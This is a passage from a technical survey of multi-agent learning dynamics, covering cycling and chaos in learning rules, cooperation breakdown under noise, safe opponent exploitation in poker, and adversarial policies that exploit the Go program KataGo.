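The oldest result concerns fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best response to the opponent's whole past record. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average play approaches equilibrium. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), Shapley found a three-action game, not zero-sum, where even the averages fail to settle. A common version is rock-paper-scissors in which a win earns 1 and a loss or tie earns 0. If the opening moves differ, play cycles through the six combinations that have a winner. It stays on each combination longer than on the one before, by a roughly constant factor, because a longer record takes longer to outweigh. The latest combination therefore always makes up a large share of the record, and the averages keep swinging. This instability helps the players, because somebody wins every round and they earn a total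 of 1 per round. At equilibrium a third of rounds are ties, so they earn only 2/3.

Even simple learners in a basic game can behave chaotically instead of settling into a repeating cycle. In *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two Person Game* (2002), Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied players who gradually adjust how often they choose each move in a generalised rock-paper-scissors game. When the game was zero-sum, some starting policies led to simple paths and others to chaos, where tiny differences in the starting policies grow until long-range prediction becomes impossible. When the game was not zero-sum, the chaos was temporary.

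In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved a more general result about follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of rules in which each player picks the mixture of actions that maximises total payoff so far minus a penalty for extreme mixtures. Gradient ascent and multiplicative weights, described below, correspond to different penalties. In continuous time, for zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

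The proof follows the players' accumulated payoff differences instead of their probabilities. The motion preserves volume, so a set of starting points cannot shrink to a single point. Another quantity stays constant along each path and stops the set from escaping to infinity. In matching pennies with gradient ascent, this quantity amounts to the squared distance x² + y². A flow that preserves volume and stays within bounds must keep returning close to where it started. The result holds even if the players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of players who compete in pairs. If the equilibria leave some actions unused, the players eventually drop those actions and circle among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

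Real programs update in finite steps, which makes the result worse. Multiplicative weights multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηu), where u is the payoff that action would have earned and η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) measures the gap to equilibrium with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows without limit as the probability of an action needed at equilibrium approaches zero. For games whose equilibrium uses every action, the paper proves that this gap does not shrink and that play moves to the boundary, where some action has almost no probability. Using different step sizes for the two players, or decreasing them over time, does not prevent this.

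*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that under a randomised version of multiplicative weights, once play has left a closed region away from the boundary of the strategy space, the expected time until it returns is infinite. The proof covers games whose equilibrium probabilities are all rational and above zero. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) proves that in almost all zero-sum games, play under multiplicative weights will not stay within a moderate range of equilibrium, although ordinary rock-paper-scissors does not meet one of the theorem's assumptions.

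### Why the average can settle when play does not

Gradient ascent in matching pennies shows how the two come apart. Each step changes x by 4hy, so adding up all the values of y over T steps gives the total change in x divided by 4h. The total change in x is limited because probabilities are limited. The average of y is therefore at most

|change in x| / (4hT),

as long as neither probability has hit 0 or 1. After the 82 steps above, x has changed by no more than 0.6, so the second player's average is within 0.04 of even odds. The same argument applies to the first player. Meanwhile the current policies have moved five times as far from equilibrium as they were at the start. A player at distance |x| from even odds has an exploitability of 2|x|, so this matters to anyone who takes the latest policy and uses it against a new opponent.

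*Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* points out that even the averages settle only approximately under regret-minimising rules with a fixed step size. Smaller steps reduce the error.

Average payoff may matter most to the players. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* notes that the chaos Sato and colleagues found in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors doesn't hurt the players in the long run, since each still averages the value of the game. The paper also studies populations that share resources and learn with fixed step sizes. In these populations, chaos leaves agents worse off on average than at equilibrium because they keep failing to coordinate.

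### Optimistic updates

A small change to the learning rule can turn the outward spiral into an inward one. Each player counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts the previous ones, which amounts to expecting the opponent's last change to happen again. In matching pennies the first player's step becomes

x′ = x + 4h(2y − y₋),

where y₋ is the value of y one step earlier, and the second player's step changes in the same way. With h = 0.05 the squared distance now shrinks by about 4.2% a step after the first few steps, and the distance halves roughly every 33 steps. Against a frozen opponent, y and y₋ are equal and the correction disappears. An optimistic learner can therefore still exploit a player who doesn't change.

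Multiplicative weights also has an optimistic version. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) trace how expectations of it have changed. Daskalakis and Panageas proved in 2019 that its current policies converge in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. Wei and colleagues showed in 2021 that this convergence is linear, meaning that the gap to equilibrium eventually shrinks by at least a fixed fraction each step. But that fraction depends on the game, and Cai and colleagues showed in 2024 that for any number of steps, there is a game with two actions per player in which the current policies are still far from equilibrium after that many steps.

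Lazarsfeld and colleagues explain the slowness. The optimistic correction depends on how much the payoffs have just changed. Near the boundary, where one action has almost all the probability, policies barely change from step to step, so there is little to correct. If δ is the smallest probability that any action has at equilibrium, and every action has some, the KL divergence after T steps shrinks like

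exp(−T · exp(−1/δ)).

They prove that no better dependence on δ is possible. Ignoring constants, the number of steps needed grows like e^(1/δ), which is about 7 when δ = 0.5 and about 22,000 when δ = 0.1. In their illustration, players got much closer to equilibrium after 1,500 steps in a game with even odds than in one where an action's equilibrium probability was 0.1.

Picking the best policy pair seen so far, instead of the latest, helps only when measured by the duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. When each player has two actions, this gap falls roughly like 1/√T in every game, compared with the best previous guarantee of T^(−1/6). But for any given period, there are games in which every policy pair stays far from equilibrium, measured by KL divergence or by the difference in probabilities. The players can therefore become hard to exploit while still choosing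 moves with quite different frequencies from those at equilibrium.

Later papers study current play for more algorithms and games. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) covers a variant of multiplicative weights that looks ahead to best responses before it updates. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) extends linear convergence to harmonic games, a class of games with conflicting interests that includes matching pennies and can have more than two players. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (2025) instead bounds the regret of optimistic multiplicative weights, also called Optimistic Hedge. Regret can be small even when current play is far from equilibrium, as it is for the circling players.

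### An error between two players who do not learn

Cooperation between two players who react to each other can collapse even if neither learns. Two tit-for-tat players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate forever if neither makes a mistake, and each earns 3 a round. Suppose instead that each move has a small probability of coming out wrong. After one accidental defection, the players take turns retaliating, so each alternates between exploiting and being exploited and averages 2.5 a round. The next error is equally likely to restore cooperation or start a run of mutual defection, and another error during that run brings back the alternation.

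In the long run, the four combinations of moves are equally common for any ε above zero and below 1. Each player cooperates half the time and averages

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

A lower error rate only delays this outcome. If both players start by intending to cooperate, the chance that a given player cooperates in round t is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^t, where ε is the error rate. With 1% errors, the gap between this chance and ½ shrinks by half about every 34 rounds.

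The effect of an accidental defection depends on how the partner reacts. If tit-for-tat defects by accident against someone who always means to cooperate, it returns to cooperation in the next round by copying the partner. If the partner defects by accident, tit-for-tat retaliates once. With 1% errors, tit-for-tat cooperates 98% of the time against this partner. At the same error rate, two players who forgive 30% of the defections they see, and otherwise play tit-for-tat, each cooperate about 97% of the time.

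Both players' policies were fixed from the start, so stopping either player from learning would change nothing. The freezing test therefore cannot show whether fixed policies are reacting to each other, but replacing one player's policy with one that ignores the other player's moves does.

### Learners that try to infer intentions

A player that could tell accidents from hostility might avoid the echo. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built such a learner for the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. It is given the error rate, treats the partner's intention as hidden, and learns from experience how the partner responds to each combination of moves. It chooses actions partly for payoff and partly for what they reveal about the partner. A simpler but otherwise similar learner treats every move as intended. The main runs lasted 5,000 rounds, with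 30 random seeds for each condition.

Paired with a copy of itself, the intention-inferring learner ended up in mutual cooperation in 80% of rounds at an error rate of 0.05, 60% at 0.10 and only 25% at 0.15. Mahadew and Shock explain the drop with Bayes' rule. Let p be the learner's estimate that a partner who has been cooperating still means to. After seeing a defection, the probability that the partner meant to cooperate is

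εp / (εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)).

The learned values of p were 0.954, 0.907 and 0.761 at the three error rates. For these values the formula gives 52%, 52% and 36%, so at an error rate of 0.15 a learner that judged single moves would stop forgiving. It would retaliate with a real defection, its partner would correctly read this as hostile, and both learners would lower their estimates further. The learners actually planned five rounds ahead, and p⁵, the chance that goodwill lasts that long, was close to the observed cooperation rate at all three error rates. Mahadew and Shock caution that three points are too few to establish the relationship.

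They report no such collapse against a fixed tit-for-tat player. Cooperation rates alone make the contrast look weak. In the tuning runs, which had five repetitions of 1,000 rounds, mutual cooperation at an error rate of 0.15 was 37% in self-play and 38% against tit-for-tat. But errors lower scores even if no learner means to defect, and they do more damage against tit-for-tat, which answers every slip. The payoffs and the error rate are enough to calculate what a learner would score by always meaning to cooperate:

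| Error rate | Self-play, measured | Self-play, both always mean to cooperate | Against tit-for-tat, measured | Against tit-for-tat, learner always means to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 2.78 | 2.81 |
| 0.10 | 2.76 | 2.89 | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| 0.15 | 2.36 | 2.83 | 2.37 | 2.50 |
| 0.20 | 1.89 | 2.76 | 2.28 | 2.38 |

Against tit-for-tat, the learner is at most 0.13 below this benchmark, so most of its decline comes from the errors themselves. In self-play, it falls as much as 0.87 below the benchmark.

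The learner's settings differed between the two columns of measurements, because Mahadew and Shock tuned them separately. Their tuning results also allow a comparison with identical settings. The figures below are mutual cooperation rates at an error rate of 0.05, for learners that plan three rounds ahead:

| Rounds between updates | Self-play | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
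| 10 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Faster learning badly damages cooperation between two learners but does no harm when the partner is fixed. This difference is better evidence of instability than the drop between error rates of 0.10 and 0.15, because the errors are the same in every row.

It also suggests that inferring intentions is not the underlying cause of the problem. Mahadew and Shock say that the simpler learner's cooperation declines gradually, which is true at the slow update rate they chose for it. But when the learner planned ten rounds ahead and updated every five, its cooperation in self-play fell from 98% without errors to 3% at an error rate of 0.05. Against tit-for-tat, it still cooperated 80% of the time. Freezing one of two trained learners would show how much of the collapse depends on continued learning. The frozen learner might have already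 learned to retaliate, in which case an error could still set off repeated retaliation, as it does between two tit-for-tat players.

Starting beliefs also affect how often learners cooperate. In the same game, with the same error rate of 0.15, learners that began by expecting reciprocity cooperated in 71% of rounds, compared with 26% for those with neutral expectations and 14% for those that expected defection.

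Cooperation also collapsed with a third partner, but in this case because the learners were exploiting a fixed opponent. The partner followed win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. With any errors at all, both types of learner stopped cooperating with it, yet their scores stayed high. A learner that always defects against this rule alternates between earning 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, while its partner averages 0.5.

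### When exploration decides the outcome

Learners also deliberately try actions other than the one that looks best. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. One neural network chose every agent's moves, based only on the last moves of that agent and its neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave each 0. If only one defected, the defector scored 1 + D and the cooperator scored −D.

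The agents chose by softmax, with a temperature that controls how random the choices are. Weng and Lee lowered the temperature over 95,000 steps of training, then switched learning off and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at a fixed temperature of 0.1. They ran each condition with 30 seeds. Agents that explored more during training cooperated less afterwards, and a larger D made this worse.

Training was stable, in that the network's value estimates stayed bounded and the estimated difference between cooperating and defecting shrank smoothly. The network was frozen during the measurements, so continued adaptation cannot have kept cooperation down. Weng and Lee attribute the fall in cooperation to the shared network, which has to serve agents in different situations and stages of learning. They argue that incentives alone don't explain it, because cooperation fell even when D stayed the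 same.

However, exploration can change incentives without changing payoffs. Defecting earns D more than cooperating in the current round, whatever a neighbour does. Cooperating is worthwhile only if neighbours respond to it later, and neighbours who choose almost at random hardly respond. A network trained on such play would correctly learn to favour defection. Once every agent defects, a single agent gains nothing by changing, so defection can continue after the exploration that produced it ends.

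Weng and Lee's remedies fit this account at least as well as their own. When the network was given both the current temperature and the stage of training, cooperation held steady or rose slightly as exploration increased, perhaps because the network could then distinguish early, random responses from later ones. Giving it the temperature alone helped at low exploration and hurt at high exploration. Splitting the agents into ten groups with separate networks made cooperation less sensitive to strong exploration, but also lowered it so much that Weng and Lee had to define collapse as cooperation below 15% for the groups, compared with 55% for the shared network. If sharing a network were the main cause, reducing the sharing should have raised cooperation.

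Weng and Lee say that random networks of neighbours eliminate cooperation, but a random network with four neighbours per agent gave nearly the same curve as the grid. Only the small-world network, which has some long-range links, kept cooperation low throughout. They also describe a test at temperature 1 as greedy play, but in their formula a temperature of 1 makes choices more random than the 0.1 used elsewhere.

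In other settings, exploration allows learning to settle. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied learning in games with random payoffs and many possible actions, and found that the range of settings in which play reaches a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, placed such players on a network and found that stability depends on how many neighbours each has, not on the total number of players. Q-learning needs little exploration to stabilise in games close to zero-sum, and more as the players' interests become less directly opposed. The stable point is not generally a Nash equilibrium, because exploration pulls every player towards choosing all actions with equal probability, which is how they play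 when exploration is unlimited.

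## Poker programs that model a particular opponent

Many poker programs build a model of one opponent's habits and choose a policy that does well against that model. This can win far more than equilibrium play, but the new policy is itself exploitable and can lose heavily to anyone who plays differently from the model.

### Best responses to particular programs

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this cost in two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, too many for an exact best response, so they approximated one in three steps:

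1. The target program plays about 5 million hands against a trivial program that never folds, and calls or raises with equal probability. This draws the target into a wide range of situations.
2. Treating similar cards as identical shrinks the game to about 6.5 billion states. The model is a count of how often the target folded, called or raised in each situation of this smaller game. Where there are no observations, the model calls.
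3. A computer calculates the exact best response to the model in the smaller game and plays it in the full one.

They did this for seven programs. Five were attempts at equilibrium play, and the other two, A60 and A80, were failed attempts to exploit others. Each best response then played all seven programs and an eighth, CFR5, which was close to equilibrium. The results are in millibets (thousandths of the smaller bet) per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

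| Target | Equilibrium program's win against the target | Best response's win against the target | Its average against the other seven | Its worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −167 | −231 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −63 | −97 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −472 | −701 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −318 | −557 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | −11 | −89 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −30 | −109 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | −2 | −50 |

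Every best response beat its target by more than the equilibrium program did, but lost on average to the other programs. A60 was a terrible player, yet it beat all six of the best responses designed for other programs. Johanson and colleagues call such counter-strategies brittle, because they do well against the modeled opponent but can do badly when the model is wrong. Even a small error in the model can reduce winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run, but the response designed for S1399 won 75 from S1239, compared with 106 for the response designed for S1239.

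### Trusting the model only part of the time

The simplest compromise is to toss a biased coin before each game to decide whether to play the best response or the equilibrium. Against the rock-heavy opponent in rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses paper with probability w, and otherwise plays each move equally often, gains 0.25w a round on average. If the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the player loses w a round on average, which is four times the gain for any value of w.

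The restricted Nash response of Johanson and colleagues gets better terms by changing the game itself:

1. Before each hand, a random draw decides how the opponent will play. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model. Otherwise it can play however it likes.
2. The opponent sees the result of the draw, but the player does not.
3. A computer finds an equilibrium of this altered game. The player's half of it is the counter-strategy for the real game.

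At p = 0 this is ordinary equilibrium play, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model. In rock-paper-scissors, the values in between can be worked out by hand:

| p | Rock, paper, scissors | Gain against the rock-heavy opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1 |

Below 2/3, the free opponent can avoid rock often enough to play each move a third of the time overall, which leaves nothing to exploit. In the middle range, the player drops scissors, which loses to rock, but still plays rock often enough to punish an opponent who switches to scissors. The coin-toss mixture would have to risk 2/3 to gain the same 1/6. Playing only paper gains 1/12 more than the middle-range strategy but triples its risk.

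Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy earns more than the counter-strategy against the model without also being more exploitable. Suppose one did. In the altered game, it would earn more than the counter-strategy whenever the opponent had to follow the model, and at least as much the rest of the time, because the free opponent already inflicts the worst possible result on the counter-strategy. The counter-strategy would then not be a best response, so it could not be part of an equilibrium.

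The trade-off between profit and safety is better in some games than in others. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that in matching pennies, every reduction in the payoff missed when a belief is right adds at least as much to the possible shortfall when it is wrong. Poker offers a much better trade-off. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found that against one opponent who called too often in Leduc poker, p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. They also compared a coin-toss mixture with a restricted response, using the same modelling method and p = 0.5 for both. The mixture and the restricted response had similar average gains, at 0.23 and 0.19 chips a hand, but their highest exploitability was 2.04 and 0.14 respectively.

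For the full game of Texas Hold'em, Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each target so that the exploitability in the smaller game was about 100 millibets. The counter-strategies then played the same eight programs:

| Target | Restricted response's win against the target | Its average against the other seven | Equilibrium program's average against those seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 85 | 37 | 59 |
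| PsOpti6 | 234 | 32 | 46 |
| A60 | 582 | 7 | 51 |
| A80 | 293 | 11 | 58 |
| S1239 | 111 | 52 | 54 |
| S1399 | 112 | 50 | 54 |
| S2298 | 31 | 57 | 62 |

The heavy losses disappeared, although the equilibrium program still did better against programs other than the target. Johanson and colleagues also let an adaptive program choose among four counter-strategies in 1,000-hand matches. Against two unfamiliar programs, it earned more than the equilibrium program when its four choices were restricted responses, but did poorly when they were best responses.

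### Models built from few observations

The restricted response to S1239 won 111 from its target, slightly more than the best response did, because the latter was best only against the model, which differed from the real program. With less data, the model differs more from the real opponent. For example, someone who chooses each move in rock-paper-scissors with equal probability will play rock at least five times in ten rounds about 21% of the time, and so look at least as rock-heavy as the opponent above.

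In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) found three ways restricted responses fail when the opponent model comes from observation. Their target opponent, similar to an earlier program called Orange, was slightly too aggressive and could lose at most 28 millibets a game in the simplified version of poker they used.

- As p rose, the counter-strategies kept earning more from the model but began to earn less from the real program.
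- With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the counter-strategy both easier to exploit and worse at exploiting the target.
- A million games of the target playing itself were useless as data. They left many situations unobserved, and the model's default of calling there could be very different from what the target would do.

The trouble is that p expresses the same confidence in every part of the model, even though some situations come up thousands of times and others never. The data-biased response gives each information set its own probability that the opponent must follow the model. One version sets it to

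P × n/(n + s),

where n is the number of observations of that situation, s is a constant and P is the maximum confidence. With s = 1 and P = 1, one observation gives a probability of 0.5 and nine give 0.9. With no observations the probability is zero, so the counter-strategy prepares for the worst instead of assuming a call.

This version and two others did not overfit, even with P = 1. One of the others ignored situations with fewer than ten observations, and the other steadily increased its confidence in the model over the first ten. But trusting the model fully after a single observation still caused overfitting, so the default of calling was only part of the problem. With 100 or 1,000 games, the version with steadily increasing confidence gained very little, but it became only marginally more exploitable when P was below 1. It could also learn something useful from self-play.

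The counts reduce the risk of relying on too little data, but they don't account for data going out of date. If an opponent changes after 999 observations, the formula still gives a confidence of 0.999, and every further observation raises it. The method therefore relies on the opponent playing much the same way throughout.

Li and Huang's program is slow to exploit opponents because it waits for a statistical test to confirm that they depart from equilibrium. Confirming that the frequency of an action has risen from 10% to 28% takes about 1,000 observations of the same kind of situation, and 800 hands provide only tens of them. Against 12 opponents with small weaknesses spread over many decisions, the program found something to exploit in one opponent after 800 hands and in seven after 5,000.

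### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response with an exploitability of 0.1 can lose 0.1 a hand for as long as the game lasts. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) sets a stricter standard, under which the player should never expect to earn less than the value of the game. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) summarises the rule as keeping track of the profit from the opponent's mistakes and risking at most that amount. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes these profits as gifts, which the algorithms count in a running total, k.

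The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. Let v be the value of the game, and u the average payoff of the player's policy against what the opponent did in a round. The balance k starts at zero and after each round becomes

k + u − v.

The player may only use policies whose exploitability is at most the current balance, k. Such a policy averages at least v − k, so the balance can never fall below zero. After T rounds, the player's average payoffs add up to Tv plus the remaining balance, which is at least Tv. This holds even if the opponent changes its strategy. An opponent that pretends to be weak must first give up some payoff, and it can win back no more than that amount later.

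The balance must count average payoffs, not gains from luck. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses each move with probability 1/3 in the first round and, if it wins, risks that point by playing paper in the second. An opponent who then plays scissors wins the point back. The first round averages zero, but a third of the time the player wins it and then loses 1 in the second, so the player averages −1/3 over the two rounds.

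The rule never lets a player exploit anyone at rock-paper-scissors. Playing each move a third of the time earns exactly zero on average against every move, so the player never receives a gift. The rule does allow exploitation in Kuhn poker. Against a player who always checks and folds, the second player's equilibrium policy earns an average of 2/9 of a unit a hand, which is 1/6 above the value of the game. The second player could win 1 unit a hand by betting after every check and otherwise keeping to the equilibrium, but that policy has an exploitability of 7/18. Three hands of equilibrium play add an average of 1/2 to the balance, which is enough to cover this risk, so the second player can then switch to the more profitable policy.

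### Larger games and learned exploiters

Recomputing a strategy for the whole game is impractical in large games, so programs search a few moves ahead and estimate the rest. Earlier exploitation methods based these estimates on the assumption that both sides would play rationally beyond that limit, so they missed any mistakes the opponent would make later. Milec and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Battleships on a 2 × 2 board, where each player hides one single-square ship. The opponent always shoots at the top left corner last, so hiding the ship there guarantees a win. An earlier method won only 25% of games when it looked one or two opposing moves ahead, and all of them when it looked three ahead.

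Their own method, Adapting Beyond Depth-limit, keeps the two possibilities of the restricted response but changes what happens at the search limit. There, a free opponent chooses from a short list of complete strategies for the rest of the game, while an opponent who must follow the model can use only the model's strategy. Later mistakes therefore affect the payoffs. The method won every Battleships game at every depth. In Leduc poker, it raised winnings from 1 to 2.3 and from 1 to 4.2 against two opponents whose mistakes came late, but only from 2.475 to 2.536 on average against 1,000 random opponents.

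Those comparisons used p = 1, which gives no protection against a wrong model. At lower values of p in Leduc poker, the method generally came closer to the ideal trade-off than its predecessor did, but its short list of strategies kept it from finding an unexploitable policy. Milec and colleagues assume throughout that the program already has a model of the weak opponent, who plays one fixed strategy.

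AlphaExploitem, the program of Murgoci and colleagues from May 2026, has to recognise the opponent from play. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, processes the record of all earlier hands in the session. Another part of the network handles the current hand. During training, the program played against strong versions of itself, a wider range of its past versions, and a set of weak opponents written by hand. Tests also included weak opponents it had never met. The results are in big blinds, a standard unit of betting, per hand:

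| | Leduc, familiar opponents | Leduc, new opponents | Kuhn, familiar opponents | Kuhn, new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Same program, earlier hands hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium play | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Best response to each opponent | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Hiding the record of earlier hands from the program removed about half of its winnings in Leduc poker, and left it no better than equilibrium play against new opponents. Most of its advantage therefore came from adapting to the opponent during the session. The program nearly broke even against an equilibrium player in Leduc poker.

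Murgoci and colleagues assume that flawed opponents do not adapt. One of the new Kuhn poker opponents switches every 50 hands between a wild style and always folding, regardless of how AlphaExploitem plays. The past versions of the program used in training could react to earlier hands, but the tests did not measure how well AlphaExploitem plays against opponents that do.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) also tested a transformer against fixed opponents in Leduc poker. The transformer earned an average of 0.106 big blinds a hand more than equilibrium play, but only 0.041 more when one extremely aggressive opponent was excluded. Against a player who called slightly too often, it earned 0.171 less than equilibrium play. Trying to exploit even a fixed opponent can therefore earn less than equilibrium play when the opponent's weakness is too slight for the program to respond to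 correctly.

### When the opponent changes

If the rock-heavy opponent switches to always playing scissors, a player who always chooses paper loses every round. If the opponent instead switches to playing each move with equal probability, the player's average payoff falls only to zero. In both cases the player's policy was optimal against its model of the opponent, but the model became false when the opponent changed. This can happen even if the learning worked correctly, and training longer on the old data would not help.

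Li and Huang tested a deliberate version of this. Their opponent first showed a serious weakness, then switched to a best response once the program had moved to exploit it. Without a limit on exploitability, the program lost an average of 1.25 chips a hand. With the limit, it calculated the exploitability of each new strategy before using it and rejected any above 0.15 chips, which reduced the average loss to 0.009 chips a hand. Both versions used the same statistical model, which could not foresee the switch, so the improvement came from the limit. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same kind of limit to the moves a program makes to learn about its opponent. Such limits require a game small enough for a computer to find the worst case.

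Detecting the change also helps. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAdapt-Poker*, tested programs in Leduc poker against opponents who changed style abruptly, drifted gradually, or set a bait and then switched. Their own program has a limited allowance for departing from equilibrium over a whole session. It returns to equilibrium play when the opponent's recent actions no longer resemble the earlier ones. The table compares each method with an equilibrium player:

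| Method | Gain against weak opponents | Result against the worst opponent | Hands needed to recover after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model | +0.110 | −0.185 | 44.6 |
| Restricted Nash response | +0.041 | −0.042 | 28.2 |
| Data-biased response | +0.049 | −0.054 | 26.8 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | +0.072 | −0.013 | 8.9 |

Without its change detector, SafeAdapt-Poker took longer to recover when an opponent changed strategy (24.9 hands), and its loss to the worst opponent nearly tripled. The strategy changes were scheduled in advance, so the slow recoveries came from outdated opponent models, not from two players adapting to each other.

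Testing a frozen copy of the program against the old and new versions of the opponent can show whether the opponent's change or the program's own training caused the loss. If the copy still beats the old version but loses to the new one, the opponent's change is enough to explain the loss. If it now loses to the old version as well, training has made the program's policy worse.

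## Attacks on Go programs whose weights are fixed

The poker programs in the previous section won most from weak players, but a program that plays far better than any human can be just as exploitable if its policy never changes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained an adversary to play against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at a setting well beyond human level, even though amateurs can beat the adversary.

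In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The number of visits is roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, but a released version doesn't learn from its losses because its weights, the numbers that determine the network's output, are fixed.

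### Training against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues call their method victim-play:

1. The adversary starts with a small, untrained network and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. It trains only on its own turns. In self-play a program can learn from both sides' moves, but here KataGo's moves would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo.
3. Its first opponents are early, weak versions of KataGo. It moves on to a stronger version once it wins often enough, and after reaching the strongest it faces increasing amounts of search.

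The adversary's search also differs from search in self-play, where a program can use its own network to predict the opponent's replies because both players have the same network. The adversary's network would predict KataGo's replies wrongly. A search that assumed sensible replies would also reject any trap that a sensible opponent avoids, even if KataGo plays into it every time. The adversary's search therefore takes KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network, which the researchers could run on any position without seeing its weights.

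This model of the opponent leaves out KataGo's search. Including the search makes the model much more accurate but multiplies the computation by the number of visits. One adversary won 15% of games against KataGo at 8 visits with the simpler model and 88% with the more accurate one.

That adversary had learned to make KataGo pass too early. The adversary then passed as well, ending the game while ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

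They repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack, which also works on the original. The adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring. It then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognises the danger only one move before the capture. The results against the unpatched program were:

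| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. More search clearly helps KataGo, but in five positions from games it had lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

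Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14.0% of the estimated compute used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's estimated compute, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

These win rates put a lower limit on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is then at least 0.946, out of a maximum of 1. Nobody can find the exact figure, because Go has too many positions to compute a best response.

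### A circle of results

The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the adversary, so its 97% win rate against KataGo does not come from being a much better Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, won games against it as both Black and White. The adversary played over 2,300 games on a public Go server and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is novice level.

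The evidence for two links in this circle is less direct than it looks. In its games against people, the adversary's search assumed that the opponent would reply like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversary does badly even against some other versions of KataGo. They also estimated KataGo's strength through a chain of comparisons with ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. The estimate assumes that a player who beats a strong player will also beat weaker ones. That is false of the adversary, but more plausible for programs that try to play good Go against everyone.

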